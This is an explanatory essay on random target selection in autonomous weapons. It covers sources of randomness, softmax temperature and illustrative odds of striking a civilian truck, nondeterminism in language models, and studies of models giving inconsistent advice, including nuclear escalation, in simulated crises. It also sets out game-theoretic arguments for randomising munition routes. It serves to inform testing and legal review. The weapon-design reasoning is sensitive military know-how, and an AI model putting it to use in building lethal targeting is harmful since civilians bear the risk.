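# Stochastic Decision-Making in Autonomous Weapons: Predictability, Testing and Accountability

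## Random choice in autonomous weapons: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its software usually scores each possible target. A designer can program the software to choose the highest score every time or to choose at random among several options according to set probabilities, which engineers call stochastic selection. A weapon that uses stochastic selection may act differently in identical situations, which makes it harder for people to test it, approve it and answer for its use.

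A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. In an invented example, one detects two military vehicles, A and B, which score 0.82 and 0.81, and a civilian truck, C, which scores 0.60. The munition attacks A. In a second trial, the same munition meets the same scene and attacks B. It worked as designed both times. The designers regarded A and B as near-equal options, meaning options whose scores differ by less than the error in the scores or by too little to matter, and left the choice between them to a random draw.

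A tester who watches both trials needs to know whether the second result is a fault or intended behavior, and how many more trials it would take to see everything the munition might do. The lawyer who reviews the weapon cares less about whether it selects A or B than about whether the random draw could ever select C. For the commander, much depends on what is next to B. If B is against the wall of a clinic, the two vehicles are not interchangeable, even though the designers treated them as if they were.

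### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The one above follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. Its categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual targets or the specific group of targets, and the weapon is meant to engage only those. If the operator selects "the vehicles in that column" rather than a single vehicle, the weapon may still choose among them at random.

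The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), where "select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. It adds that a crude weapon can still be highly autonomous in its targeting.

The directive sorts weapons by how forces intend to use them, which testers have found awkward because they need to know what the weapons can do. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) made this objection in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. People learn from tests whether a system should run unsupervised, so that judgement is a poor starting point for designing the tests.

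More recently, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the munition, although software that assigns targets to many munitions at once may soon select the targets. If they are right, the draw between A and B could take place in a command system far from the munition, and a tester who examined only the munition would miss it. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover such software.

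### Perceiving, reasoning and selecting

The ICRC describes any autonomous system as a loop in which it senses, "thinks" (processes the data with control software) and acts. Understanding random choice requires a more detailed description of the middle step. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) divided machine decisions into perceiving, reasoning and selecting a course of action in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*.

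In the example, the system first perceives, turning raw camera and radar signals into three objects, two of which look like military vehicles. It then reasons about each object's status and what attacking it would achieve, which produces the scores. Finally, it uses the scores to select one action. Sparrow and colleagues chose "select" over "decide" because the machine has already made many decisions by that point, such as whether a patch of signal is an object and what kind. They also conceded that some AI systems do not divide cleanly into these stages. A neural network trained to go straight from image to action may have no point at which an engineer could read the scores of 0.82 and 0.81.

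This division is useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the munition attacks C. It may have misclassified the truck as an armoured vehicle, or recognised the truck but given it the wrong score, or both steps may have worked as designed and the random draw selected C from its options. These three cases look the same from outside, and Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers therefore need to measure what happens inside the decision process as well as record what the weapon hit.

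Porter and colleagues classify decisions differently, by what they are about: setting a goal, defining the current situation, or choosing the next action. By "decision" they mean a selection among alternatives, which implies no awareness. Choosing A over B is a choice of next action. They are fairly relaxed about that kind because testers have handled it successfully in many systems, such as autopilots, and usually know what to measure. Their confidence may not carry over to a random draw. The theory of problem solving they rely on describes an agent that chooses its actions "for non-random reasons". The munition meets that condition only partly, because it shortlists A and B for such reasons but then picks between them at random.

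### Deterministic and stochastic policies

Engineers call the rule that maps what a system perceives to an action, or to probabilities of actions, a policy. It may be a few written lines or the product of training. A deterministic policy is a function, *a* = π(*s*), that gives one action *a* for each perceived situation *s*. If the policy always chooses the highest score, the munition attacks A every time.

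A stochastic policy assigns each action a probability, π(*a* | *s*), which is the probability of action *a* given state *s*. The probabilities add up to 1, and a random draw picks the action. In an even draw between the two military vehicles, A and B each have probability 0.5 and C has 0. The probabilities can be fixed in the code even though the result of the draw varies.

A designer could instead spread the probability over everything in view, in proportion to some function of the scores. Under the formula most common in machine learning, the civilian truck would then have a nonzero chance of being chosen. A reviewer who is told only that a weapon "chooses at random" therefore learns very little, and would have to ask which options the draw can include and with what probabilities.

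### Repeatability, reliability and predictability

People use these words loosely, and a random draw affects each of them differently.

Repeatability means that the same inputs and the same starting state always give the same action. The munition with the even draw is not repeatable. However, the inputs can differ even when the scene is the same. For example, a gust might move the aircraft a metre and a cloud might dim the image, so that A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.83. A deterministic munition would then attack B. An observer on the ground who sees A attacked once and B attacked once therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the munition chose at random.

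Reliability is how often a system performs its function without failing. A munition that nearly always hits the vehicle it has selected is reliable in that sense, whichever vehicle that is. But the measure depends on how the function is defined. If the function is "destroy the highest-scoring target", the even draw fails about half the time, but if it is "destroy one military vehicle", attacking B is not a failure. The Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on AI decision tools for the military, adds that reliability is hard to gauge when the same input may produce different outputs. One successful trial is weaker evidence of reliability for such a system than for a machine that always responds the same way.

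Predictability is how well people can forecast what a system will do, or what effects it will have, in given circumstances. It depends on what people know as well as on the machine. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told states discussing such weapons that predictability needed defining only because reliability, the older engineering standard, was no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines that can learn. Wallach says predictability comes in degrees and can in theory be expressed as a probability. Someone who knows the munition's rule can correctly forecast "A, with probability one half", but that forecast is little help to a commander worried about the clinic.

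The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability in much the same way, and it defines predictability in two senses. The narrow sense means knowing how the system carries out its task, and the broad sense means knowing what will happen once it is activated. An anti-personnel landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense. It reliably detonates when a certain weight presses on it, and the mechanism is well understood, but nobody can say who will step on it or when.

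The ICRC traces narrow unpredictability to complex software, especially machine learning, whose workings people cannot follow. A random draw between targets A and B is unpredictable for a different reason. An engineer can read the few lines of code that perform the draw and understand the process completely, yet still be unable to predict which target it will select. A deterministic neural network can give the same answer every time for the same input, for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Randomness and opacity are therefore separate problems, and removing one from a weapon does not remove the other.

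Opacity is closer to what the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) means by a lack of understandability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the institute, Holland Michel (2020) wrote that an AI system should do what people expect (predictability) and do it for intelligible reasons (understandability). Holland Michel treated the right level of each as a question to ask about each use of a particular weapon. In *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the study, UNIDIR conceded that it was unclear how anyone would measure or enforce such levels.

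There is an intelligible reason why the munition attacked a military vehicle and not the truck, but only the random draw explains why it attacked vehicle A and not the identical vehicle B. Whether that explanation is good enough seems to depend on whether anyone had cause to want a reason for choosing between A and B, and with both vehicles on open ground, perhaps nobody did.

### Two cases that pull the ideas apart

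A weapon can be repeatable and still unpredictable. The ICRC gives the example of a loitering weapon that searches for a particular type of radar signal, moves towards the source and detonates. Even if the same signal always produces the same attack, the user does not know which radar the weapon will find, where or when it will strike, or whether civilians will be close by. This variation comes from the surroundings and requires no randomness in the software.

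Conversely, a random choice of target can have predictable effects. Suppose that A and B in the running example are two vehicles of the same type, a few hundred metres apart on an empty salt flat, with no civilian for many kilometres, and that the munition chooses at random between only those two. Nobody can predict which one it will attack, but the effects that matter to the law and to the commander are predictable, because a successful attack will destroy one military vehicle and harm no civilian.

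If the same munition, with the same code, is used in a town where B stands by the clinic, the forecast of its effects no longer holds, although the draw has not changed. This fits the ICRC's point that predictability depends not only on a weapon's design but also on the environment, the task and the options open to the system. A draw adds uncertainty about harm only to the extent that the options differ in the harm they would do. Harm is far more uncertain in the radar case, which has no draw, than on the salt flat, which has one.

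### Who has to judge the weapon

Several people handle these questions in turn. The American system is a convenient guide because much of its procedure is public.

The developer writes or trains the policy, decides how close two scores must be to count as near-equal, and is best placed to know whether a random draw exists. Developmental testers examine the weapon while its design can still change and check it against its technical requirements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for them, warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or untestable, and that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. Operational testers later try the weapon in realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who would use it.

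The legal reviewer assesses whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states bound by it to conduct this review. Approving officials then weigh the whole file. An autonomous weapon that falls under the Pentagon's senior review needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

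The commander comes last, activating the weapon in a particular place on a particular day. The ICRC is mostly concerned with this person, who will find it difficult to meet the legal duties of an attack without being able to foresee its consequences. Yet the commander is also the furthest from the code, and depends on others to pass on the developer's knowledge of the selection rule. This can fail as early as testing. Porter and colleagues report that several systems have already become black boxes to their own testers because the software was claimed as proprietary. If a tester cannot find out that the weapon chooses between A and B at random, the commander is unlikely to hear of it.

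### How little is public

Very little public information exists on how fielded weapons choose among several valid targets. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software. It cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition. Simple rules make deterministic selection likely but not certain, since a rule for breaking ties at random is also simple.

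More recent accounts do not settle the matter. Bondar and Mande wrote in 2026 that no one had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia's V2U had come closest, but later in the same article they described Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Neither statement explains how such a drone chooses between two vehicles. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about its own reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, despite months of questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

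Public sources do not show whether any weapon now in service chooses at random among targets. Design literature and other AI systems give reason to take the possibility seriously. Several standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, produce probabilities over actions instead of a single action, and chatbots commonly draw each word at random from a probability distribution. A weapon built with the same tools could also choose at random, or its makers could disable random choice before delivery. This is decent evidence that designers are able to build such a weapon, but almost no evidence of how often they have done so.

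## Finding where the randomness comes from

Suppose the munition attacks target A in one trial and target B in the next, and nobody has told the tester about a random draw in the software. A programmer may have included one deliberately. Or the software may always choose the target with the highest score, and something as small as the order in which a processor added numbers may have changed which target scored highest. These causes have different remedies, so the tester has to identify the cause before anyone can decide whether to accept the behaviour.

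### Draws that designers put in

The simplest source is a line of code that generates a random number between 0 and 1, then selects A if the number is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Most software gets such numbers from a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If the munition takes a new seed from its clock at each start, the tester will see A and B about equally often. If the tester can fix the seed and nothing else varies, the munition will attack the same vehicle in every run of the scene, even though it still chooses by a draw.

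Engineers already do this with language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a change to SGLang, a program for running such models, that lets users set a seed for each request and get the same output every time, even with random sampling on. Engineers also had to make the underlying arithmetic repeatable, which slowed the program by about 34% on average.

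Random tie-breaking is easier to overlook, because a programmer may regard it as a routine detail. A rule that chooses randomly only when two scores are exactly equal will almost never apply if the scores run to many decimal places. A rule that treats any gap under 0.02 as a tie would apply to A and B, but with a margin of 0.005 it would select A every time. If tie-breaking is the source, the variation will stop abruptly as the tester moves the vehicles and the gap between their scores grows. Some tie-breaks are unintentionally random. If software takes the first of two equal options from a list, its choice depends on the order in which the list was filled, and so perhaps on which sensor reported first.

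Some planners vary because they use random simulations to compare actions, even though they don't choose the final action at random. They simulate many possible futures for each action, such as the vehicle driving off before the munition arrives, and then take the action with the best average result. Suppose the true chance of a successful attack is 0.82 for vehicle A and 0.81 for vehicle B, and the planner estimates each from 1,000 simulated attacks. B will come out ahead in a little over a quarter of runs. With 10,000 simulations for each vehicle, that falls to about 3%. (These figures, like all those below for the munition, are illustrations and not data about a real weapon.) A tester can recognise this source of randomness because the variation shrinks when the planner has more time. If the planner works until a deadline, a busy processor increases the variation because fewer simulations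 finish in time.

Learned policies are the hardest of the deliberate sources of randomness to inspect. Many reinforcement-learning methods produce probabilities over actions because the software has to try actions at random during training to learn how well they work. Some also reward the software for keeping the probabilities spread out. A single setting in the code may determine whether the finished weapon still chooses at random, but the probabilities come from a neural network's many numerical weights and change with the scene. A tester who read the code would see that the weapon chooses at random, but not how likely each choice is. The weapon might choose A and B equally often at noon and almost always choose A at dusk.

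### How temperature sets the odds

Designers who want the odds to follow the scores commonly use the softmax rule:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*, *s*ᵢ is its score, and the sum runs over all the options. *T* is the temperature, which sets how evenly the system spreads its choices over options with different scores.

Only the gaps between scores matter. At a temperature of 0.02, B is 0.01 behind A, so its weight relative to A's is exp(−0.01/0.02), or about 0.61. C is 0.22 behind, so its weight is exp(−11), or about 0.000017. Dividing each weight by the total, about 1.61, gives the first row below.

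| Temperature | A (military, 0.82) | B (military, 0.81) | C (civilian, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62% | 38% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 36% | 35% | 29% |

From the first row to the second, the split between A and B changes only modestly, but the chance of attacking the civilian truck rises from about one in 96,000 to about one in 18. The temperature therefore determines whether the munition will ever, in practice, choose a clearly worse option. Even at a very low temperature, C can still be selected unless some other rule removes it first.

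The chance of a bad selection also rises with the number of poor options. With twenty civilian trucks like C in view at a temperature of 0.1, the draw selects one of them about 54% of the time, although any particular truck is unlikely to be chosen. A tester who tried the munition against a single truck would badly underestimate the danger on a busy road.

The tester also needs to know the scale of the scores to interpret a temperature. If the same software scored objects out of 100 and gave A 82 points, B 81 and C 60, then at a temperature of 1 it would choose A 73% of the time, B 27%, and C almost never.

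### Noise and timing

Without the draw, a gust or a cloud can still change which vehicle scores highest. How often this happens depends on the size of the errors in the scores. Suppose camera noise or vibration adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gap between A's and B's scores then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. B comes out ahead if the noise overturns A's lead of 0.01, which is about 0.71 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 24% of the time.

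The munition would therefore attack B in roughly one trial in four. It would practically never attack C, whose score is more than fifteen standard deviations below A's. Small errors of this kind can change the choice between near-equal options but very rarely select the clearly worse one, whereas a softmax draw at a temperature of 0.1 sometimes selects it.

Noise can also make one kind of draw look like another. If the same errors are added to the tie-break with a margin of 0.02, the measured gap falls inside the margin about 74% of the time, and the draw splits those cases evenly. In nearly all the others, the munition selects A without a draw. Overall, it attacks A in 61% of trials and B in 39%, while a softmax draw at a temperature of 0.02, on scores without noise, gives 62% and 38%. No practical number of flights over this one scene would distinguish the two designs, yet only the softmax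 design could ever select C. To tell them apart, the tester would have to read the code or feed the selection software scores for which the two rules behave differently.

Real errors are seldom this simple. Haze that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the choice, but a shadow that falls only on A could make the munition choose B in every trial until the sun moves. A tester who flew all the trials in one morning would see what looked like a stable preference for B.

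Timing also adds variation. A weapon that combines camera and radar data may have to decide at a set moment using whatever has arrived, so a radar return that comes a few milliseconds late will be missing from the score. This fault tends to appear only when the whole system runs at full speed, because each part may work correctly when tested alone and slowly.

### An estimated probability is not a draw

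Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, warn military readers that modern AI works by "fundamentally stochastic processes". They mean that a machine-learning model estimates the most likely output from patterns in its training data, so any single result may be wrong. The warning is sound, but the word "stochastic" could lead testers to look for random variation between runs. As Stadelmann and colleagues explain, developers normally fix a model's parameters before deployment. Given the same image and the same arithmetic, such a model produces the same estimate every time. If a classifier gives an object in that image a 0.82 probability of being a military vehicle, it will give 0.82 on every run, rather than calling the object a truck in 18% of them.

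Their best example is a visual inspection model that judges about 95% of images correctly. If inspecting an item takes 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. They conclude that one should expect every use to give a wrong overall result. This goes too far, because the same calculation implies that about one item in five is inspected without an error.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster, because images of one item share a camera and lighting, and often the same awkward surface. Fewer items would then have an error. In the extreme case, where the model got all 30 images of an item right or all 30 wrong, only 5% of items would be affected.

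Whichever figure is right, it describes results across many different items, not repeated runs on the same item. If the model misreads the twelfth image, running it again on the same 30 images produces the same mistake. The munition could likewise mistake one particular truck, seen from one particular angle, for an armoured vehicle in every one of a thousand reruns. Repeating a trial is a good way to detect a random draw, but finding an error like this one takes trials with other trucks and other angles.

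### Language models, with sampling on and off

Several of these sources are combined in language models, which armed forces are putting into systems that advise commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Variation in such a system's output could change which targets a commander considers, even though the system is not an autonomous weapon.

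A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that if the temperature is above zero, the model then picks the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most probable token.

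The obvious test is to set the temperature to zero and see whether the variation stops, but some models don't allow this. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, lists the setting as removed from Claude Opus 4.7.

Even when testers can set the temperature to zero, a model's output often still varies. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. Accuracy differed between runs by as much as 15%. In one condition, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not produce the same text all ten times for any of them.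 Newer models vary too. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports two runs of a coding model, M2.7, at temperature zero, in which 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail.

Atil and colleagues also ran one of their models on their own processors, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, and got identical results every time. This suggests that the variation comes from how companies run the models rather than from the models themselves.

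As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. When a language model gives different outputs for the same input, the usual cause is that the server handles requests from many users in batches. The batch size changes with traffic, which changes the order in which the software adds numbers. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this hardly ever happens when a language model is producing text. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also treats batches as the main concern and unordered additions as uncommon.

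To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the software add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42 seconds at best.

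A munition that processes one image at a time on its own computer should avoid most of this variation. One that scores everything in view as a single batch may not, because a fourth vehicle entering the scene could alter the last digits of A's score. That would change the munition's choice only if the scores for A and B were almost equal, or if the selection rule magnified the difference.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured when such small changes matter. The researchers ran several open models 50 times in each set-up on four kinds of processor. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference came from softmax, which turns a small change in score into a large change in probability only when rival options are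 close. With the munition at a temperature of 0.02, raising A's score by 0.01 increases its probability from 62% to 73% and leaves C's negligible. Fu and colleagues add that changing the temperature doesn't alter the options' order of probability, but variation in the arithmetic can reverse it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern in final decisions. A model called Jev judged five times whether pieces of text met set criteria. On one set of student answers, it changed about 3% of its verdicts, and in each of those cases its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Testers can therefore use probabilities near 0.5 in a single run to decide where to look for variation.

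A small change can still grow large over a trajectory, the whole sequence of perceptions, choices and actions in one run. Richard and colleagues point out that each step sets the conditions for the next, so early variation carries forward. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), researchers had language models run a simulated supply chain and repeated games with identical prompts, seeds and settings. A measure of how much a factory's orders exaggerated swings in demand was 6.9 in one game and 113.4 in its repeat. A munition's choice between A and B could likewise result from a slight difference in an early turn that brought it over the road from the north instead of the south. In that case, a tester who examined only the final selection would find nothing random in it.

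Memory also makes the source of randomness harder to find. An agent that stores what it has seen may behave differently a week later, even if its software hasn't changed. To repeat a trial, a tester must therefore reset the agent's memory as well as the scene.

### Language models in simulated crises

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) published the first close study of this variation in a military setting, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four from OpenAI, an invented crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the president should do. They ran 20 simulations per model, each collecting 20 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.

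They scored inconsistency by comparing every pair of answers with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and subtracting the result from 1. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret these scores, they altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

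All five models showed differences of that kind. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now, while the second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting naval crews use flares and sound cannons. Lower temperatures reduced the inconsistency, but at a temperature of 0.2 the four OpenAI models' answers still differed by more than rewording would explain.

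The researchers then set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and less than that for GPT-4. Their abstract reports a larger effect, that such rewording can produce more inconsistency than sampling does. Bigger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had effects closer to sampling at 0.6 or 0.8. Rewording may not explain all of the inconsistency attributed to it, because Atil and colleagues found that two of the same models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, vary at temperature zero even when the prompt stays the same. Still, two officers who describe the same situation in different words may get different advice from a system with no random sampling.

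*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times at a temperature of 1, choosing from a fixed list of options. In crises where the options ran from no escalation to nuclear use, a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the models nearly always said no, and all five answers agreed on 99% of prompts.

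Sampling may not account for all of the disagreement, because Jensen and colleagues reshuffled the options before every run. In the escalation questions, the models chose each position on the list about 17% to 23% of the time (an even spread would be 20%), so they had no strong general preference for a position. The order could still have changed individual answers where two options were nearly tied. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to repeat each prompt with the order fixed.

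The results also show why a tester should not assume that a consistent model is safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation questions, but it recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run.

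## Deciding whether to allow random choice

Once a tester has traced the variation to a deliberate random draw, the developer and the approving officials must decide whether to keep the draw. The main military reason to keep it is that an enemy can learn and exploit a fixed rule.

### An enemy who learns the rule

Suppose a munition can approach its target by either of two routes, and the enemy has enough air defences to guard only one. The munition succeeds with probability 0.9 on an unguarded route. Route 1 offers some cover, so it still succeeds there with probability 0.3 if the enemy guards it. On route 2, which is open ground, the figure is 0.1. (All the figures for munitions and units in this section are invented illustrations.)

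| | Enemy guards route 1 | Enemy guards route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Munition takes route 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Munition takes route 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the munition always takes route 1, the enemy will notice after a few attacks and move the guns there, and the chance of success will fall to 0.3. Always taking route 2 will lower it to 0.1. The best fixed choice therefore guarantees only 0.3.

Now suppose the munition takes route 1 with probability *p*. Its chance of success is 0.3*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p* if the enemy guards route 1, and 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p* if the enemy guards route 2. Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the worst case is least bad when they are equal, at *p* = 4/7, where both are about 0.56. Even an enemy who knows the rule and the odds cannot push the chance of success below that, provided nobody can foresee the individual draw.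 John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests has a solution of this sort, although in some games the solution is a fixed choice.

The enemy's best reply is also to guard route 1 with probability 4/7, which limits the munition to 0.56 on either route. The two routes therefore have equal expected value against a competent enemy. Random choice is rational when the routes are nearly equal. If one route were clearly better, the munition should take it, and the enemy would shift the guns until it was no longer better.

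However, the designer cannot work out what odds to use from equal values alone. Given two equal scores, a softmax rule would take each route half the time. That guarantees only 0.5, because the enemy's best response would be to guard route 2. The designer needs the whole table to arrive at 4/7.

The draw can also lower the success rate if the enemy is not adapting. If the guns are on route 1 only 30% of the time, a munition that always takes route 1 succeeds 72% of the time, while one that draws with odds of 4/7 still succeeds only 56% of the time.

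The argument applies less well to targets. A and B have similar scores because they look alike, not because an enemy has adjusted them to be equal. An enemy could still use decoys to exploit a rule of always attacking the highest score. If an inflatable tank scores highest, at 0.83, ten munitions following that rule would all hit it, whereas an even draw over the decoy, A and B would waste only about three. But inflatables are cheap, and if the enemy put out twenty with similar scores, an even draw would waste about nine of the ten munitions.

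### Machines that fail alike

Another argument for randomness is the risk of faults shared by a whole force. Sparrow and colleagues warned that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) wrote that a single faulty weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If every weapon of that type had the same fault, large numbers could turn on their own side together, which Scharre calls mass fratricide. The cause might be a software error, hacking, an unexpected feature of the surroundings or an enemy who has learned to manipulate the weapons' behaviour.

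Suppose 100 units can each use one of two options, such as two ways of navigating without satellite signals. One option has a defect nobody knows about and always fails, and the two options are equally likely to be the defective one. If a fixed rule sends all the units to the same option, either none fail or all 100 do. If each unit chooses independently at random, with equal odds, about 50 fail, and the number falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. Both rules average 50 failures, but the standard deviation is 50 under the fixed rule and 5 under random choice.

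Whether the narrower spread is better depends on what the force needs. If the mission requires 30 working units, the fixed rule succeeds half the time and independent draws succeed almost always. If it requires 70, the fixed rule still succeeds half the time, but independent draws almost never do. If a single failure would be intolerable, because a failed unit might hit a hospital, the fixed rule at least offers an even chance of no failures, whereas independent draws make some failures practically certain.

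The draws also have to be independent. If all 100 units start from the same seed and make the same calls to the random number generator, they all select the same option, and the force is back to 0 or 100 failures. Spreading the risk does not require chance, though. A planner could assign one option to the odd-numbered units and the other to the even-numbered ones, and exactly 50 would fail. Random assignment improves on this only if an enemy might work out the pattern.

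If the units go one at a time and report back, the advantage mostly disappears, since a commander who sees the first unit fail can switch the other 99 to another option. Scharre treats the time between a failure and a person's correction as central to the risk of any autonomous system, and independent draws help most when that time is long. They do not help with a fault that affects every option. If all 100 units mistake a particular ambulance for an armoured vehicle, choosing their navigation methods at random will vary how they reach it but will not correct the mistake.

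### What the commander needs to know

Scharre says that people control an autonomous system in two ways, by predicting what it will do in a given environment and by correcting it when it goes wrong. Operators can't correct a munition that has lost its radio link, so they can only rely on prediction, and a random draw makes the munition's behavior harder to predict.

How much this matters depends partly on what the rules require of a commander. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not approve each target. A commander who has judged it acceptable to attack either A or B could probably meet that standard without knowing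 which one the munition will attack.

Coordination is harder to preserve when munitions choose targets at random. Two munitions that choose independently between vehicles A and B, with equal odds, will attack the same vehicle half the time and leave the other untouched. With ten munitions choosing this way among ten vehicles, about three or four vehicles are left untouched on average. Munitions that can communicate could divide the targets among themselves, but an enemy may jam their communications. Troops who plan to advance after the strike also need to know which vehicle will still have a crew.

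The most serious objection is that targets with equal scores can differ in the harm that attacking them would cause to civilians. B's score of 0.81 may mean only that it is very probably a military vehicle, without accounting for the clinic beside it. Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires Article 36 reviews, also requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least (Article 57(3)). If B is against the clinic wall and A is on open ground, an even draw would select the wrong vehicle half the time.

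There is good reason to treat a random choice of route or timing differently from a random choice of target. When a munition chooses its route at random, the enemy cannot prepare, but the commander still knows which vehicle it will attack. The commander loses that knowledge when the munition chooses its target at random, because chance then determines who dies.

The distinction is not absolute, because randomising the manoeuvre can also change the risk to bystanders. One route may pass over a village, where a munition that the enemy shoots down would fall on houses. A random delay of up to ten minutes may let a bus pull up beside A. A designer who randomises only the manoeuvre still has to check that the possible routes and times pose similar risks to people nearby.

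### Picking, choosing and killing

Even on an empty salt flat, where A and B do not differ in any way that matters to the commander, some people will object to a machine choosing at random whom to kill. Philosophers have written a good deal about choosing without reasons, but mostly about more peaceful cases.

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing, which means selecting an option because one prefers it. People pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none, as when a shopper takes one of many identical tins of soup from a shelf.

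On this account, a draw between A and B is acceptable as picking only if there is already enough reason to attack one of them. The draw can settle which vehicle the munition attacks, but it cannot justify the attack. The account also requires indifference between the two vehicles. A commander who knows about the clinic is not indifferent, and would want to choose between them rather than let the software pick.

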